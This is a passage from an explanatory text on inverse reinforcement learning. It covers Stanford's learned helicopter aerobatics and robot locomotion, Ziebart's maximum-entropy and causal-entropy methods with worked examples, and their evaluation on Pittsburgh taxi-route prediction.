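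This theorem assumes a known reward and unknown dynamics, the reverse of what the 2004 paper assumes. It also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the true dynamics, which Abbeel and colleagues consider highly unlikely for their helicopters. The loop still worked, and Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) report in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* that they never needed more than three rounds.

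Their model predicts the helicopter's accelerations from its current motion and controls. For rolling, it has the form

roll acceleration = B × roll rate + C × stick position + D + noise,

and linear regression finds B, C and D from the recordings. Adding up the accelerations over time gives the next velocity, position and orientation. In this model, gravity is the only force that depends on which way up the helicopter is. The researchers could therefore use recordings of upright flight to predict upside-down flight, where their sensors were less accurate. Five minutes of upright flying provided enough data for the first flips and rolls.

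### Choosing the reward weights in 2006

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used this model for four maneuvers that they believed no autonomous helicopter had completed before. In a flip, the helicopter rotates forward through 360 degrees while staying in place. It loses height partway through because its rotor can't push it upward when it is vertical. Once it is upside down, it reverses the angle of its blades to climb back. A roll is the same maneuver done sideways.

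The other two maneuvers, called funnels, are circles that the helicopter flies sideways, with either its tail or its nose pointing to the center. It tilts so that the rotor's thrust both holds it up and pulls it inward. For a speed v, a radius r and gravity g, the angle of tilt θ satisfies

tan θ = v²/(rg),

so a circle with a radius of 5 meters at 5.3 meters per second requires a tilt of about 30 degrees.

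The researchers specified the target path for each maneuver by hand. The reward was a weighted sum of 24 features, which penalized squared departures from the target, large control inputs, rapid changes in the inputs, and errors that built up over time. They tried to choose the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. They recorded a pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm on the recording, but flying with the intermediate weights it produced was often unsafe.

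They don't say why. One likely reason is that the algorithm can rule out a bad provisional reward only after trying the policy that follows from it. Trying a bad policy is harmless in a driving simulator but could wreck a real helicopter.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights by hand, "following the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm. They compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's, found the features that differed most, and raised or lowered the weights on those. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it hadn't done when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls. The same weights worked for the roll.

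The helicopter flew twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 meters and a heading error of 15 degrees. The researchers say that expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most, though they give no measurements of human funnels. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues described the helicopter's flips and rolls as reliable but only at a novice's level.

### From a reward to control commands

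Once the reward and the dynamics are set, finding the controls is a forward problem. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) solves it efficiently when the dynamics are linear and the penalties are quadratic. Kalman's inverse problem concerned the same kind of system.

A small invented example shows how LQR works backward from the end of a flight. Let e be the helicopter's distance from its target and u a correction, so that the next distance is e + u. Each step costs e² + u², and the final distance costs its square. At the last decision, the controller minimizes u² + (e + u)², and the best correction is u = −0.5e. The total cost from that point on, including the current e², is 1.5e². At the decision before, the controller minimizes u² + 1.5(e + u)². The best correction is −0.6e, and the total cost from there is 1.6e². The controller can continue like this back to the start. At each step it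 gets a rule for correcting errors and a cost-to-go, the cost it expects from that point on.

A helicopter's dynamics are not linear, so the program approximates them with a linear model near a given path. It solves the LQR problem for that approximation, simulates the resulting controls, builds a new approximation around the path they produce, and repeats the process. The 2006 and 2008 papers call this method differential dynamic programming. In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues correct the name to Gauss–Newton LQR, because true differential dynamic programming includes an additional higher-order term.

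For flips and rolls, the method failed at first because the target path was too far from anything the helicopter could fly. The researchers solved this by starting with a fictional helicopter that followed the target almost automatically. Its next state was

α × target state + (1 − α) × state predicted by the model,

and they lowered α from 0.999 to 0 in small steps, finding good controls at each one.

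The penalty on rapid control changes caused another problem, because flips need such changes. The program therefore first planned the controls for an undisturbed flip, then penalized only unplanned changes.

From 2008 on, the computer also recalculated the helicopter's controls twenty times a second during the flight. Each time, it started from the helicopter's actual position and planned the next two seconds, using the precomputed cost-to-go for everything after that. This helped most in strong wind. On one windy day, a gust pushed the helicopter so far off course that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, which it could not have done with the precomputed controls alone.

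### One path from several flights

In the tic-toc, the helicopter pitches quickly back and forth with its tail toward the ground, like an upside-down clock pendulum. The researchers repeatedly tried to design a path for this maneuver by hand, and every attempt failed. A path has to look right and be physically possible, and the tic-toc combines pitch, thrust and movement in ways that are hard to work out.

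The path a pilot demonstrates is flyable but imperfect. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) noticed that a pilot's repeated attempts often go wrong in different ways, so together they may show the path the pilot intended. Simply averaging the attempts doesn't work, partly because their timing varies. If the helicopter reaches a peak of 10 meters at the third second of one flight and at the fifth second of another, the average can have two peaks of about 5 meters. Even if the timing matched, the average might be a path the helicopter can't fly.

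Coates and colleagues instead assume that there is one hidden, ideal path, and that each flight is a noisy copy of it that runs too fast in some places and too slow in others. The path includes the full state and the controls at every moment. If z is the hidden path and y is one recorded flight, the main equations are

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + βₜ + noise

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + δⱼ + noise.

In the first equation, f is the general model of the dynamics, so the ideal path must stay close to something the helicopter can fly. The term βₜ corrects errors that the model makes at the same point in every flight. In the second equation, τ(j) is the moment on the ideal path that matches the j-th recorded point. The term δⱼ represents slow drift, since even an expert struggles to keep a tumbling helicopter in one place.

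The researchers could also add advice to the program. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, they specified that the helicopter should stay in place, with some allowance for error because a perfectly stationary flip is impossible. For the airshow, they specified that loops should lie in a vertical plane.

The timing and the ideal path are both unknown, but each is fairly easy to estimate if the other is known. The program therefore alternates between them:

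1. Guess the timing by stretching each flight evenly to the length of the hidden path.
2. Keep the timing fixed and estimate the hidden path, along with the amount of noise in each part of the model.
3. Keep the path fixed and find the best timing for each flight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Step 2 uses a Kalman smoother, which combines predictions and measurements according to how reliable they are. Suppose that at some moment the dynamics predict a height of 14 meters with a variance of 1, while two aligned flights show 10 and 12 meters, each with a variance of 4. If we ignore the rest of the flight, the best estimate is

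(14/1 + 10/4 + 12/4) / (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 13 meters.

The prediction counts four times as much as either measurement because its variance is a quarter of theirs. The actual smoother applies this weighting to the whole state and also takes later moments into account.

Step 3 uses dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that can match a word spoken slowly with the same word spoken quickly. The hidden path has about twice as many time steps as an average flight. Consecutive recorded points in a flight can match steps that are one, two or three apart on the hidden path. If the heights on the hidden path are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a flight's recorded heights are 0, 2, 3 and 6, the flight fits perfectly with moves of two, one and three steps.

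For real recordings, the program scores every allowed match and builds up the best sequence one point at a time:

best score for point j at time t = fit of point j at time t + the highest value, over t′ = t − 1, t − 2 and t − 3, of (best score for point j − 1 at time t′ + log probability of moving from t′ to t).

This finds the best timing for a fixed path, but fixing the path is an approximation, and the alternation is not guaranteed to improve the original objective. The researchers report that it worked very well in practice.

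Aligning the flights also improved the model of the dynamics. The general model could be wrong by up to 3 g, or three times the acceleration of gravity, during some aggressive maneuvers. Abbeel and colleagues blame this mainly on what the state leaves out, especially the air that the rotor has set in motion. These effects are hard to measure, but they tend to be similar at the same point in each repetition. The program therefore fitted a separate model for each moment t, giving data from moment t′ the weight

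exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²),

with σ between one and two seconds. At σ = 1 second, data from half a second away gets a weight of 0.78, and data from two seconds away gets only 0.02.

### How well the helicopter flew

For a new maneuver or airshow, the pilot Garett Oku flew about ten demonstrations, and the researchers usually gave the program the best five or so. They also needed 20 minutes of general flight data, which they could reuse for every maneuver. Teaching the helicopter a new maneuver took less than an hour.

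The tic-toc succeeded on the first attempt. In the rolls, the spread of the helicopter's position fell from about 4.6 meters with the 2006 controller to about 2.3 meters, and the helicopter used less thrust. The first airshow included loops, stall turns, rolls, a tic-toc and a fast backward funnel called a hurricane, which the helicopter flew without pausing to recover between them. On its first autonomous run, the helicopter was typically 3.29 meters from the target path. After the researchers added data from its own flights to the model, as in the 2005 algorithm, this distance fell to 1.75 meters. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues added a second airshow with 14 maneuvers.

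Coates and colleagues say that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. They support this with plots in which the helicopter repeats its path more consistently than the pilot did, and with the pilot's agreement that it flew better than he had. Their numerical results compare the helicopter with the earlier controller or with its own target path, not directly with the pilot.

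A learner could plausibly improve on its teacher because errors that differ from flight to flight tend to cancel out. The loops the program inferred were rounder than the pilot's uneven ones, even though nobody had specified that loops should be round. An error that the pilot made every time would remain in the path unless the researchers' advice corrected it.

The 2010 account also describes autorotation, a landing without engine power. As the helicopter descends, air flowing through the rotor keeps it spinning. The helicopter then uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down just above the ground. All 25 autonomous landings were gentle and caused no damage.

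For the final slowdown, the researchers deliberately changed the pilot's best demonstration to make it slower. The pilot could judge his height better than the helicopter's sensors could, and he liked to come in fast and convert the speed into rotor spin at the right moment. The helicopter could measure its rotor speed more accurately than he could, so a slower approach was safer for it.

The pilot demonstrated ordinary flips but not the maneuver called chaos, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly around its own vertical axis. Few pilots can do it. The helicopter could perform chaos only because Abbeel and colleagues worked out how to build it from the flips. They redesigned the controller to follow the tilt of the rotor and ignore the direction of the nose, then added a constant spin of 320 degrees per second.

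### How much of this was inverse reinforcement learning?

Very little of the helicopter work was inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The table shows where each part of the aerobatic system came from.

| Part of the system | 2006 | 2008 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Learned from flights | Learned from flights, with a separate model for each moment |
| Target path | Set by hand | Inferred from demonstrations, with some advice |
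| Reward weights | Set by hand, guided by inverse reinforcement learning | Set by hand |
| Controls | Computed from the other parts | Computed from the other parts |

Coates and colleagues also distinguish their work from inverse reinforcement learning, which they say extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". The 2010 account, however, describes the method under the heading of learning a reward function. This is partly right, because the reward penalizes departures from the inferred path. Atkeson and Schaal used the same kind of reward for a robot arm in 1997.

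Learning the path also made the ambiguity of rewards much less important. If the helicopter can fly the target path exactly, doing so incurs no deviation penalty, whatever the weights are. The weights then matter only when something pushes the helicopter off the path, where they determine, for example, whether regaining height takes priority over correcting heading. If the path is impossible to fly, some error is unavoidable throughout the maneuver, and the weights determine which kind. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that a fairly wide range of rewards worked well with the inferred paths, which was often not the case with paths designed by hand.

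Live Science covered the work under the headline *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, which leaves out both the pilot and the engineers who chose the reward. The article itself explains that the helicopter learned by observing an expert.

### Learned weights on the ground

A helicopter over an open field can repeat the same path, but a ground robot crossing rocks needs a new path for each stretch. The ground robot therefore has more to gain from a reward that applies to new places. Two related Stanford projects did learn reward weights from demonstrations.

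In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007) taught a four-legged robot to cross very rough terrain. A full demonstration would have to show the best position for every footstep, which they say is difficult even for an expert. Their method instead accepts separate advice about different levels of the task. A teacher can draw a good route for the robot's body and mark the best foothold within a small area.

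Kathy Ge's slides on Abbeel and Ng's work, presented in a university course, describe the robot's training. The robot walked straight across a fairly simple board, taking evenly spaced steps. The teacher marked a better foothold near each of the roughly 20 steps, along with the best route for the body. From these labels, the algorithm learned a reward with 25 features, which the robot used to plan its way across terrain it had not trained on.

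Kolter and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the results were better than any published before. Both kinds of advice seem to have been necessary. According to *Hierarchical*, a reader's notes on the paper, a robot with only the foothold advice took detours, and one with only the route advice could not cross the test terrain.

The other project was a planner for a robotic car. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrated drives to infer how a planner should balance several costs. An ordinary planner could then use the learned costs, as with Carnegie Mellon's off-road robots. According to Ge's slides, the costs covered how sharply the car turned, how smooth its path was, how close it came to obstacles, and how well it lined up with the lot's main directions. A driver demonstrated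 in one parking lot, and the car then had to plan a route in another, given only a map, a starting point and a destination.

The slides show three driving styles, a nice one, a sloppy one, and one that allowed reversing. A single set of weights chosen by an engineer could not have produced all three. The planner had the same cost terms available each time, so the differences between the drivers had to come from the weights it learned from them.

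## What does the maximum-entropy method do about ambiguity?

The maximum-entropy method selects a single distribution over behavior from the many that match an expert's feature totals. The reward remains ambiguous, because different rewards can produce the same distribution. Ziebart and colleagues published the method in 2008 and used it to predict the routes of taxi drivers. Two years later, they revised it for environments where actions have random outcomes.

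### Many mixtures with the same features

The 2008 paper identifies a second ambiguity, in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, besides the familiar ambiguity of rewards. If the expert is not optimal, many different mixtures of policies match the expert's feature totals.

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, with zero, one and two left turns. The number of left turns is the only feature, and the driver averages half a left turn per trip. A learner can match this average by splitting its trips evenly between the zero-left-turn and one-left-turn routes. It can also match it by taking the zero-left-turn route on three trips out of four and the two-left-turn route on the other.

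With Abbeel and Ng's projection method, the result depends on which route the learner starts with. If it starts with the route that has one left turn, it ends with the even split. Otherwise, it ends with the three-to-one mixture. Each mixture gives one of the routes zero probability, although the driver's average gives no reason to exclude it.

### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues chose among such distributions with the principle of maximum entropy, which they take from a 1957 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The entropy of a distribution P measures how uncertain it is:

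H = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ),

where the sum is over every path ζ. Entropy is zero if one path is certain, and highest if all paths are equally probable. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the known averages, so that the learner adds no preferences of its own. For the driver's three routes, the options compare as follows:

| Distribution | No left turns | One | Two | Entropy |
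|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Three-to-one mixture | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 0.90 |

A short calculation gives the general form of the answer. Let f_ζ be the feature totals of path ζ, and let f̃ be the average totals in the recordings. The learner maximizes H subject to

Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard technique is to give each constraint a multiplier, here θ for the features and μ for the sum of the probabilities. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

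−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + μ = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product θ·f_ζ has the form of a path's total reward, so the learner can treat the multipliers as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. In the example, θ is about −0.83, so each left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.43.

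The maximum-entropy method can also account for the driver who took road A on seven days out of ten and road B on three. Maximum margin planning gave A a reward 10 higher than B's and never predicted B. The maximum-entropy method makes the difference log(7/3), or about 0.85, and gives B a probability of 30%. A reward of zero is no longer consistent with all behavior, because it now predicts that every path is equally probable.

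*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) gives another reason for the principle, extending earlier work on statistical prediction. Suppose a forecast receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The maximum-entropy forecast for the three routes has an average penalty of 0.90 for any driver who averages half a left turn per trip. No other forecast has a lower worst-case average penalty. The even split, for example, has an infinite penalty if the driver ever takes the route with two left turns. This is a good argument for using the distribution to predict a driver, but it does not show that the weights describe what the driver wants.

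### Finding the weights

The weights that give the maximum-entropy distribution are also the ones that make the recordings most probable under the formula for P(ζ). The average log probability of the recordings is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ),

and its gradient is

∇L = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

which is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals the learner expects under its current weights. If the driver makes fewer left turns than the learner expects, the weight on left turns goes down.

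With a weight of 0, the learner in the example averages one left turn per trip. The driver averages 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5, and a step of size 1 lowers the weight to −0.5. The learner then averages 0.68 left turns, so the next step lowers the weight to −0.68. The steps get smaller as the weight approaches −0.83, where the two averages match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

When each action has only one possible outcome, L has no local peaks where the search could get stuck. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues contrast this with the Boltzmann action model of Ramachandran and Amir and of Neu and Szepesvári. Fitting that model is not a convex problem, and the result is not guaranteed to match the expert's return.

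With few recordings, f̃ is only an estimate. Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing a margin of error in each feature total has the same effect as penalizing the absolute size of that feature's weight. Ng and Russell put the same kind of penalty on rewards in their first linear program.

### The backward and forward passes

Computing the gradient requires an average over all paths. A trip with 30 two-way forks has more than a billion possible paths, which is too many to list, so the 2008 algorithm computes the average in two passes through the states.

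The backward pass starts at the end of the trip, where Z = 1, and computes the total weight of all the ways to continue from each earlier state:

Z(s,a) = exp(θ·f(s)) × Σ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s,a)

The probability of taking action a in state s is then Z(s,a)/Z(s).

The forward pass starts with the probabilities of the starting states. At each step, it uses the action and transition probabilities to compute the agent's probability of being in each state. Adding these probabilities over time gives D(s), the expected number of visits to s, and the gradient is f̃ − Σ D(s)f(s).

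Loops can make Z infinite. Suppose a driver at an intersection can circle either of two blocks, with a reward of −0.5 each time, or go on to the destination. The paths with n loops have a combined weight of (2e^(−0.5))ⁿ, or about 1.21ⁿ, so the sum over all n grows without limit even though every loop has a negative reward. It converges only if the reward for each loop is below −log 2, or about −0.69. Ziebart and colleagues argue that reward weights fitted to trips that end will always give a finite Z. In practice, their algorithm uses a large, fixed number of steps.

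Snoswell, Singh and Ye found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the published passes only approximate the visit counts, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most software for the method had copied the approximation. Their exact version learned rewards more accurately and also handles recordings of different lengths.

### Three paths and label bias

Ziebart and colleagues use a small road map to compare their method with the Boltzmann action model. Three paths lead from A to B. At A, the driver can choose path 3 or a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. All three paths have the same reward, which we can set to zero.

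In the backward pass, Z is 1 at B and 2 at the fork, because two paths continue from there. At A, the road to the fork has a weight of 2 and path 3 has a weight of 1. The driver therefore takes the road to the fork with probability two thirds and then chooses either path with equal probability, so each of the three paths has a probability of one third.

The Boltzmann action model compares only the best reward available after each action. At A, both actions lead to a best reward of zero, so each gets 50%. Paths 1 and 2 share one of those actions and split its 50% at the fork, so each gets 25%. The probabilities at each choice must add up to 1, so a path competes only with the alternatives at that point and not with paths that branched off earlier. Researchers who label sequences, such as the words in a sentence, call this problem label bias.

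Label bias can make a worse path the most probable. If path 3 has a reward of −0.5, the action model still gives it a probability of 38%, compared with 31% for each of the others. The maximum-entropy model gives it 23% and the others 38% each. Label bias can also distort the inferred reward. If drivers consider all three paths equally good, they may use them equally often, but the action model with equal rewards predicts that they use path 3 half the time. To match their behavior, a learner with this model has to lower path 3's reward by log 2, or about 0.69.

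However, giving equal paths equal probability is also an assumption about people. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver may think of them as one route and choose it half the time. The better prediction would then be 25% for each of them and 50% for the remaining path. Which model is right depends on how drivers see their options, and that has to be tested on real trips.

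### When outcomes are random

So far, each action has had a certain outcome. For random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies a path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Ziebart and colleagues present this as an approximation. They assume that randomness has little effect on behavior and that the partition function is the same for all random outcomes.

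In an invented example, the assumptions fail badly. A safe action always pays 2. A risky one pays 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The formula gives these weights:

risky: 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 2,203.5

safe: e² ≈ 7.4

The predicted probability of the risky action is 2,203.5 / 2,210.9, or about 99.7%. Almost all of the action's weight comes from the winning outcome, because the exponential makes a reward of 10 count about 22,000 times as much as a reward of zero, while the outcome's low probability reduces its weight only by a factor of ten. The partition function, which the approximation treats as constant, is about 2,600 times as large when the gamble would win as when it would lose.

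The paper also gives a formula without the approximation, although it is usually impractical to compute. In this example, the formula predicts the risky action 21% of the time. Oddly, it does so by treating the agent as if the agent knew in advance whether the gamble would win, so the agent nearly always gambles when it would win and rarely when it would lose.

A learner that uses the approximation can also infer the wrong reward. Suppose an expert takes the risky action 27% of the time, and the learner is given every payment except the prize. To match that rate, the learner would estimate the prize at about 2.9 instead of 10.

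*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) simplifies an example from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. In the 2008 formula, the danger lowers the shortcut's value by only about log 2, or 0.69, because the bad outcome adds almost nothing to the sum. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the formula gives the shortcut a higher probability than the safe path, although the shortcut's expected return is always far worse.

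None of this affects the 2008 predictions of taxi routes, because the researchers modeled the road network as having no random outcomes.

### Maximum causal entropy

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues fixed the problem by maximizing a different kind of entropy. An agent choosing an action knows what has happened so far but not what will happen next. Causal entropy therefore measures the uncertainty of each action A given only the states S and actions up to that moment:

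H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

The learner maximizes this while matching the features, and treats the transition probabilities as fixed. The solution is a set of equations known as the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = θ·f(s) + log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

The maximum-entropy equations replace the highest action value in the ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal policy with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the action values, which is a smooth version of the maximum. For action values of 1 and 2, the maximum is 2 and the smooth version is about 2.3.

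In the same notation, the 2008 method computes

Q(s,a) = log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp V(s′),

which applies the smooth maximum to the outcomes as well as the actions, as if the agent could choose its luck. That makes the risky action worth 7.7. The 2010 method takes an ordinary average, so the risky action is worth 1 and the safe one 2. The probability of the risky action is then e / (e + e²), or about 27%.

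If every action has only one possible outcome, the two formulas for Q are the same, and Gleave and Toyer prove that the methods agree. The three paths from A to B still have a probability of one third each. The soft Bellman equations also describe the agent discussed earlier that receives an entropy bonus, with its temperature set to 1.

Snoswell and colleagues later derived the 2008 formula more rigorously, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Among all distributions over paths that match the features, the formula gives the one closest to the weights that the transition probabilities alone would give. But that distribution can alter the probabilities of chance outcomes. In the gambling example, it gives the winning path a probability of 99.6%, although no policy can win more than 10% of the time. If the learner considers only distributions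 that a policy could produce, minimizing the same divergence is equivalent to maximizing causal entropy. The derivation therefore justifies the formula as a statistical model, but not as a description of how an agent chooses.

### Three simulated tests

Ziebart and colleagues compared the 2008 and 2010 methods on a simulated chase. Three agents took turns moving on a four-by-four grid, and each move succeeded with a probability between 20% and 100%, depending on the agent. Each agent also liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. The learners trained on five recordings of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. The 2010 causal method consistently made better predictions across six settings. The comparison was very small but reasonably fair, because the agents followed optimal policies with randomly chosen planning horizons, so the data did not come from either model.

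A second test used a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The demonstrations came from an optimal controller with noise added to its actions. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The causal method learned a cost whose best controller hovered better than the demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues say this controller is always at least as good as the demonstrations when the cost depends on squared quantities.

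The third test involved an expert who could not see the full state, a case that Ng and Russell had left open. A simulated mechanic tested and replaced parts of a car that wouldn't start, without knowing which part had failed. The learner's model made each action depend only on what the mechanic had observed so far. Even with a tenth as much training data, it predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies.

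### A problem with only one answer

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, changed the forward problem so that behavior determines the cost. In their version, the environment has passive dynamics, the probabilities of each next state if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose any other probabilities for the same next states, but incurs a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its choice and the passive dynamics. It also incurs an unknown cost in each state.

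If v(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onward, the best policy moves to s′ with a probability proportional to

p(s′|s) × exp(−v(s′)),

where p is the passive dynamics. Suppose an object drifts left or right with equal probability, and the expert makes it go right 80% of the time. The odds have changed from one to one to four to one, so being on the left must cost log 4, or about 1.4, more than being on the right. The learner can then calculate the cost of each state from these values.

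The answer is unique because the learner already knows the cost of acting. In the example, if the object would go right 80% of the time without control, the same recordings would show no preference. The researchers concede that a critic might say they are solving a different problem, but they reply that many physical systems have passive dynamics and that an ordinary MDP can often be approximated in this form.

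They also found that the 2008 maximum-entropy method solves a special case of their problem, in which every possible next state is equally likely when no control is applied. Their own algorithm, OptV, estimates v directly, so it doesn't have to solve the forward problem. On a grid with obstacles, it gave the same result as the maximum-entropy method about 20 times faster. Because the grid was an ordinary MDP, the match with the expert was only approximate. Still, the learned policy's cost was only 6% above the best possible on the smallest grid and 0.3% above on the largest.

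### What is still ambiguous

In a 2007 abstract, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that their method "removes the ambiguity about reward functions" found in earlier work. In the same paragraph, they conceded that the data may not determine the expert's exact reward. Snoswell and colleagues also say that the method resolves the ambiguity because it gives a unique set of reward weights.

The maximum-entropy distribution over paths is always unique, at least when outcomes are certain, because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear. The weights are unique only if no combination of features has the same total on every path.

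The three routes to work show what happens otherwise. Each route has two turns, so a route with fewer left turns has more right turns. If the designer includes both kinds of turn as features, a weight of −0.83 on left turns and 0 on right turns gives the maximum-entropy distribution. So does a weight of 0 on left turns and 0.83 on right turns. The first reward describes a driver who dislikes turning left, and the second describes a driver who enjoys turning right.

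The ambiguity from shaping also remains. Gleave and Toyer prove that potential-based shaping does not change the policy in the maximum causal entropy model, whatever the dynamics. But multiplying the reward by ten does change it.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule as a convention for picking a single reward from those that fit a policy.

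A designer can also make the weights unique by leaving features out. With only left turns as a feature, the learner returns a weight of −0.83, which implies that the driver dislikes left turns. With only right turns, it returns 0.83, which implies that the driver enjoys right turns. Both weights fit the driver's trips equally well, but they give different predictions for a new road with no turns. The first makes the new road exactly as likely as the old route with two right turns, while the second makes the old route about five times as likely as the new road.

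## How well did these models predict taxi routes and pedestrians?

On taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the maximum-entropy model's predicted routes shared an average of 79% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72% for always choosing the fastest route. Most of the improvement came from learning which roads drivers prefer, which other methods could also do, and only about a sixth was specific to maximum entropy. The same research group then predicted how people walk indoors, and researchers at Google later applied related methods to the world's road network.

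### From GPS readings to decisions

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS recordings of more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving by 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. A companion paper on the same data, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), describes the drivers as experts who know alternative routes and how conditions affect them. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years, with a median of nine years.

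The GPS devices took a reading every 6 to 10 seconds. At 30 miles per hour a cab travels 80 to 130 meters in that time, so it can pass through an intersection between readings, and the readings are also noisy. The researchers worked out which roads each cab took with a particle filter, a program that simulates many vehicles driving around the map and concentrates on those that best match the readings. This turned each recording into a sequence of road segments.

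The researchers then split the sequences into trips wherever a cab had been nearly stationary for long enough. This is harder with taxis than with private cars, because letting out a passenger can take no longer than waiting at a red light. They discarded roughly 30% of the resulting 13,000 or so trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403.

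The MDP has more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and more than 900,000 actions, one for each possible move from one segment to the next. A route's 22 features count the miles driven by road type, by speed category and by number of lanes, and the turns of each kind, such as straight, left and hard left.

Strictly speaking, each destination creates a different MDP. The researchers handled this by making the destination a state where costs stop accumulating and keeping everything else the same. A left turn then has the same cost on the way to the airport as on the way to a hospital, so every trip helps to estimate that cost, and one set of weights serves every destination. This assumes that drivers make the same trade-offs wherever they are going, which might fail if, for example, airport passengers are more often in a hurry. The researchers also pooled all 25 drivers, so the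 weights describe the group rather than any one driver.

### The size of the gain

Every model received the start and destination of each test trip and predicted the route between them. The researchers measured the average share of distance that matched the driver's route, and the percentage of trips on which at least 90% of the distance matched:

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with a 90% match |
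|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Boltzmann action model, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than the fastest-route program did, or about two thirds of a mile on a ten-mile trip. The share of trips on which it matched at least 90% of the distance was almost ten points higher, a difference of about 730 of the 7,403 trips. This is a useful improvement, but the model still fell short of 90% on nearly half the trips.

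Maximum entropy's lead over the action model was much smaller. When both models chose the route with the lowest learned cost, maximum entropy was ahead by 1.05 points on distance and 2.2 points on close matches, or about 165 trips. Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements over all the other models were statistically significant, but with thousands of test trips, even a small difference can be significant. Label bias, the action model's tendency to favor routes with fewer branches, therefore seems to have only modestly harmed its choice of a single best route.

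The choice of model may matter more for probabilities. The average log probability of a driver's route was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the action model, so the maximum-entropy model typically gave the actual route almost three times the probability. This comparison may favor maximum entropy, though, because to save time the researchers trained that model to divide its probability among a limited class of reasonably good routes, not all possible routes.

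The fastest-route program was also a weak baseline. It estimated travel time from each road's length and speed category, without information about turns or traffic. The learned model could penalize turns, and it added 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made of many short roads. These penalties might reflect a dislike of turning and stopping, or just the time that intersections take. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a better estimate of travel time rather than from drivers' preferences, and the recordings are not enough to tell the two apart.

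### Adding traffic and time of day

The researchers had good reason to think 22 fixed features were too few. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, they asked 21 college students to choose routes on four maps under six conditions, such as during rush hour or after snow. On the map the students knew best, no more than eight chose the same route under any condition, and only six kept the same route under all six conditions. Four commercial map services did not all recommend the same route either. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students chose.

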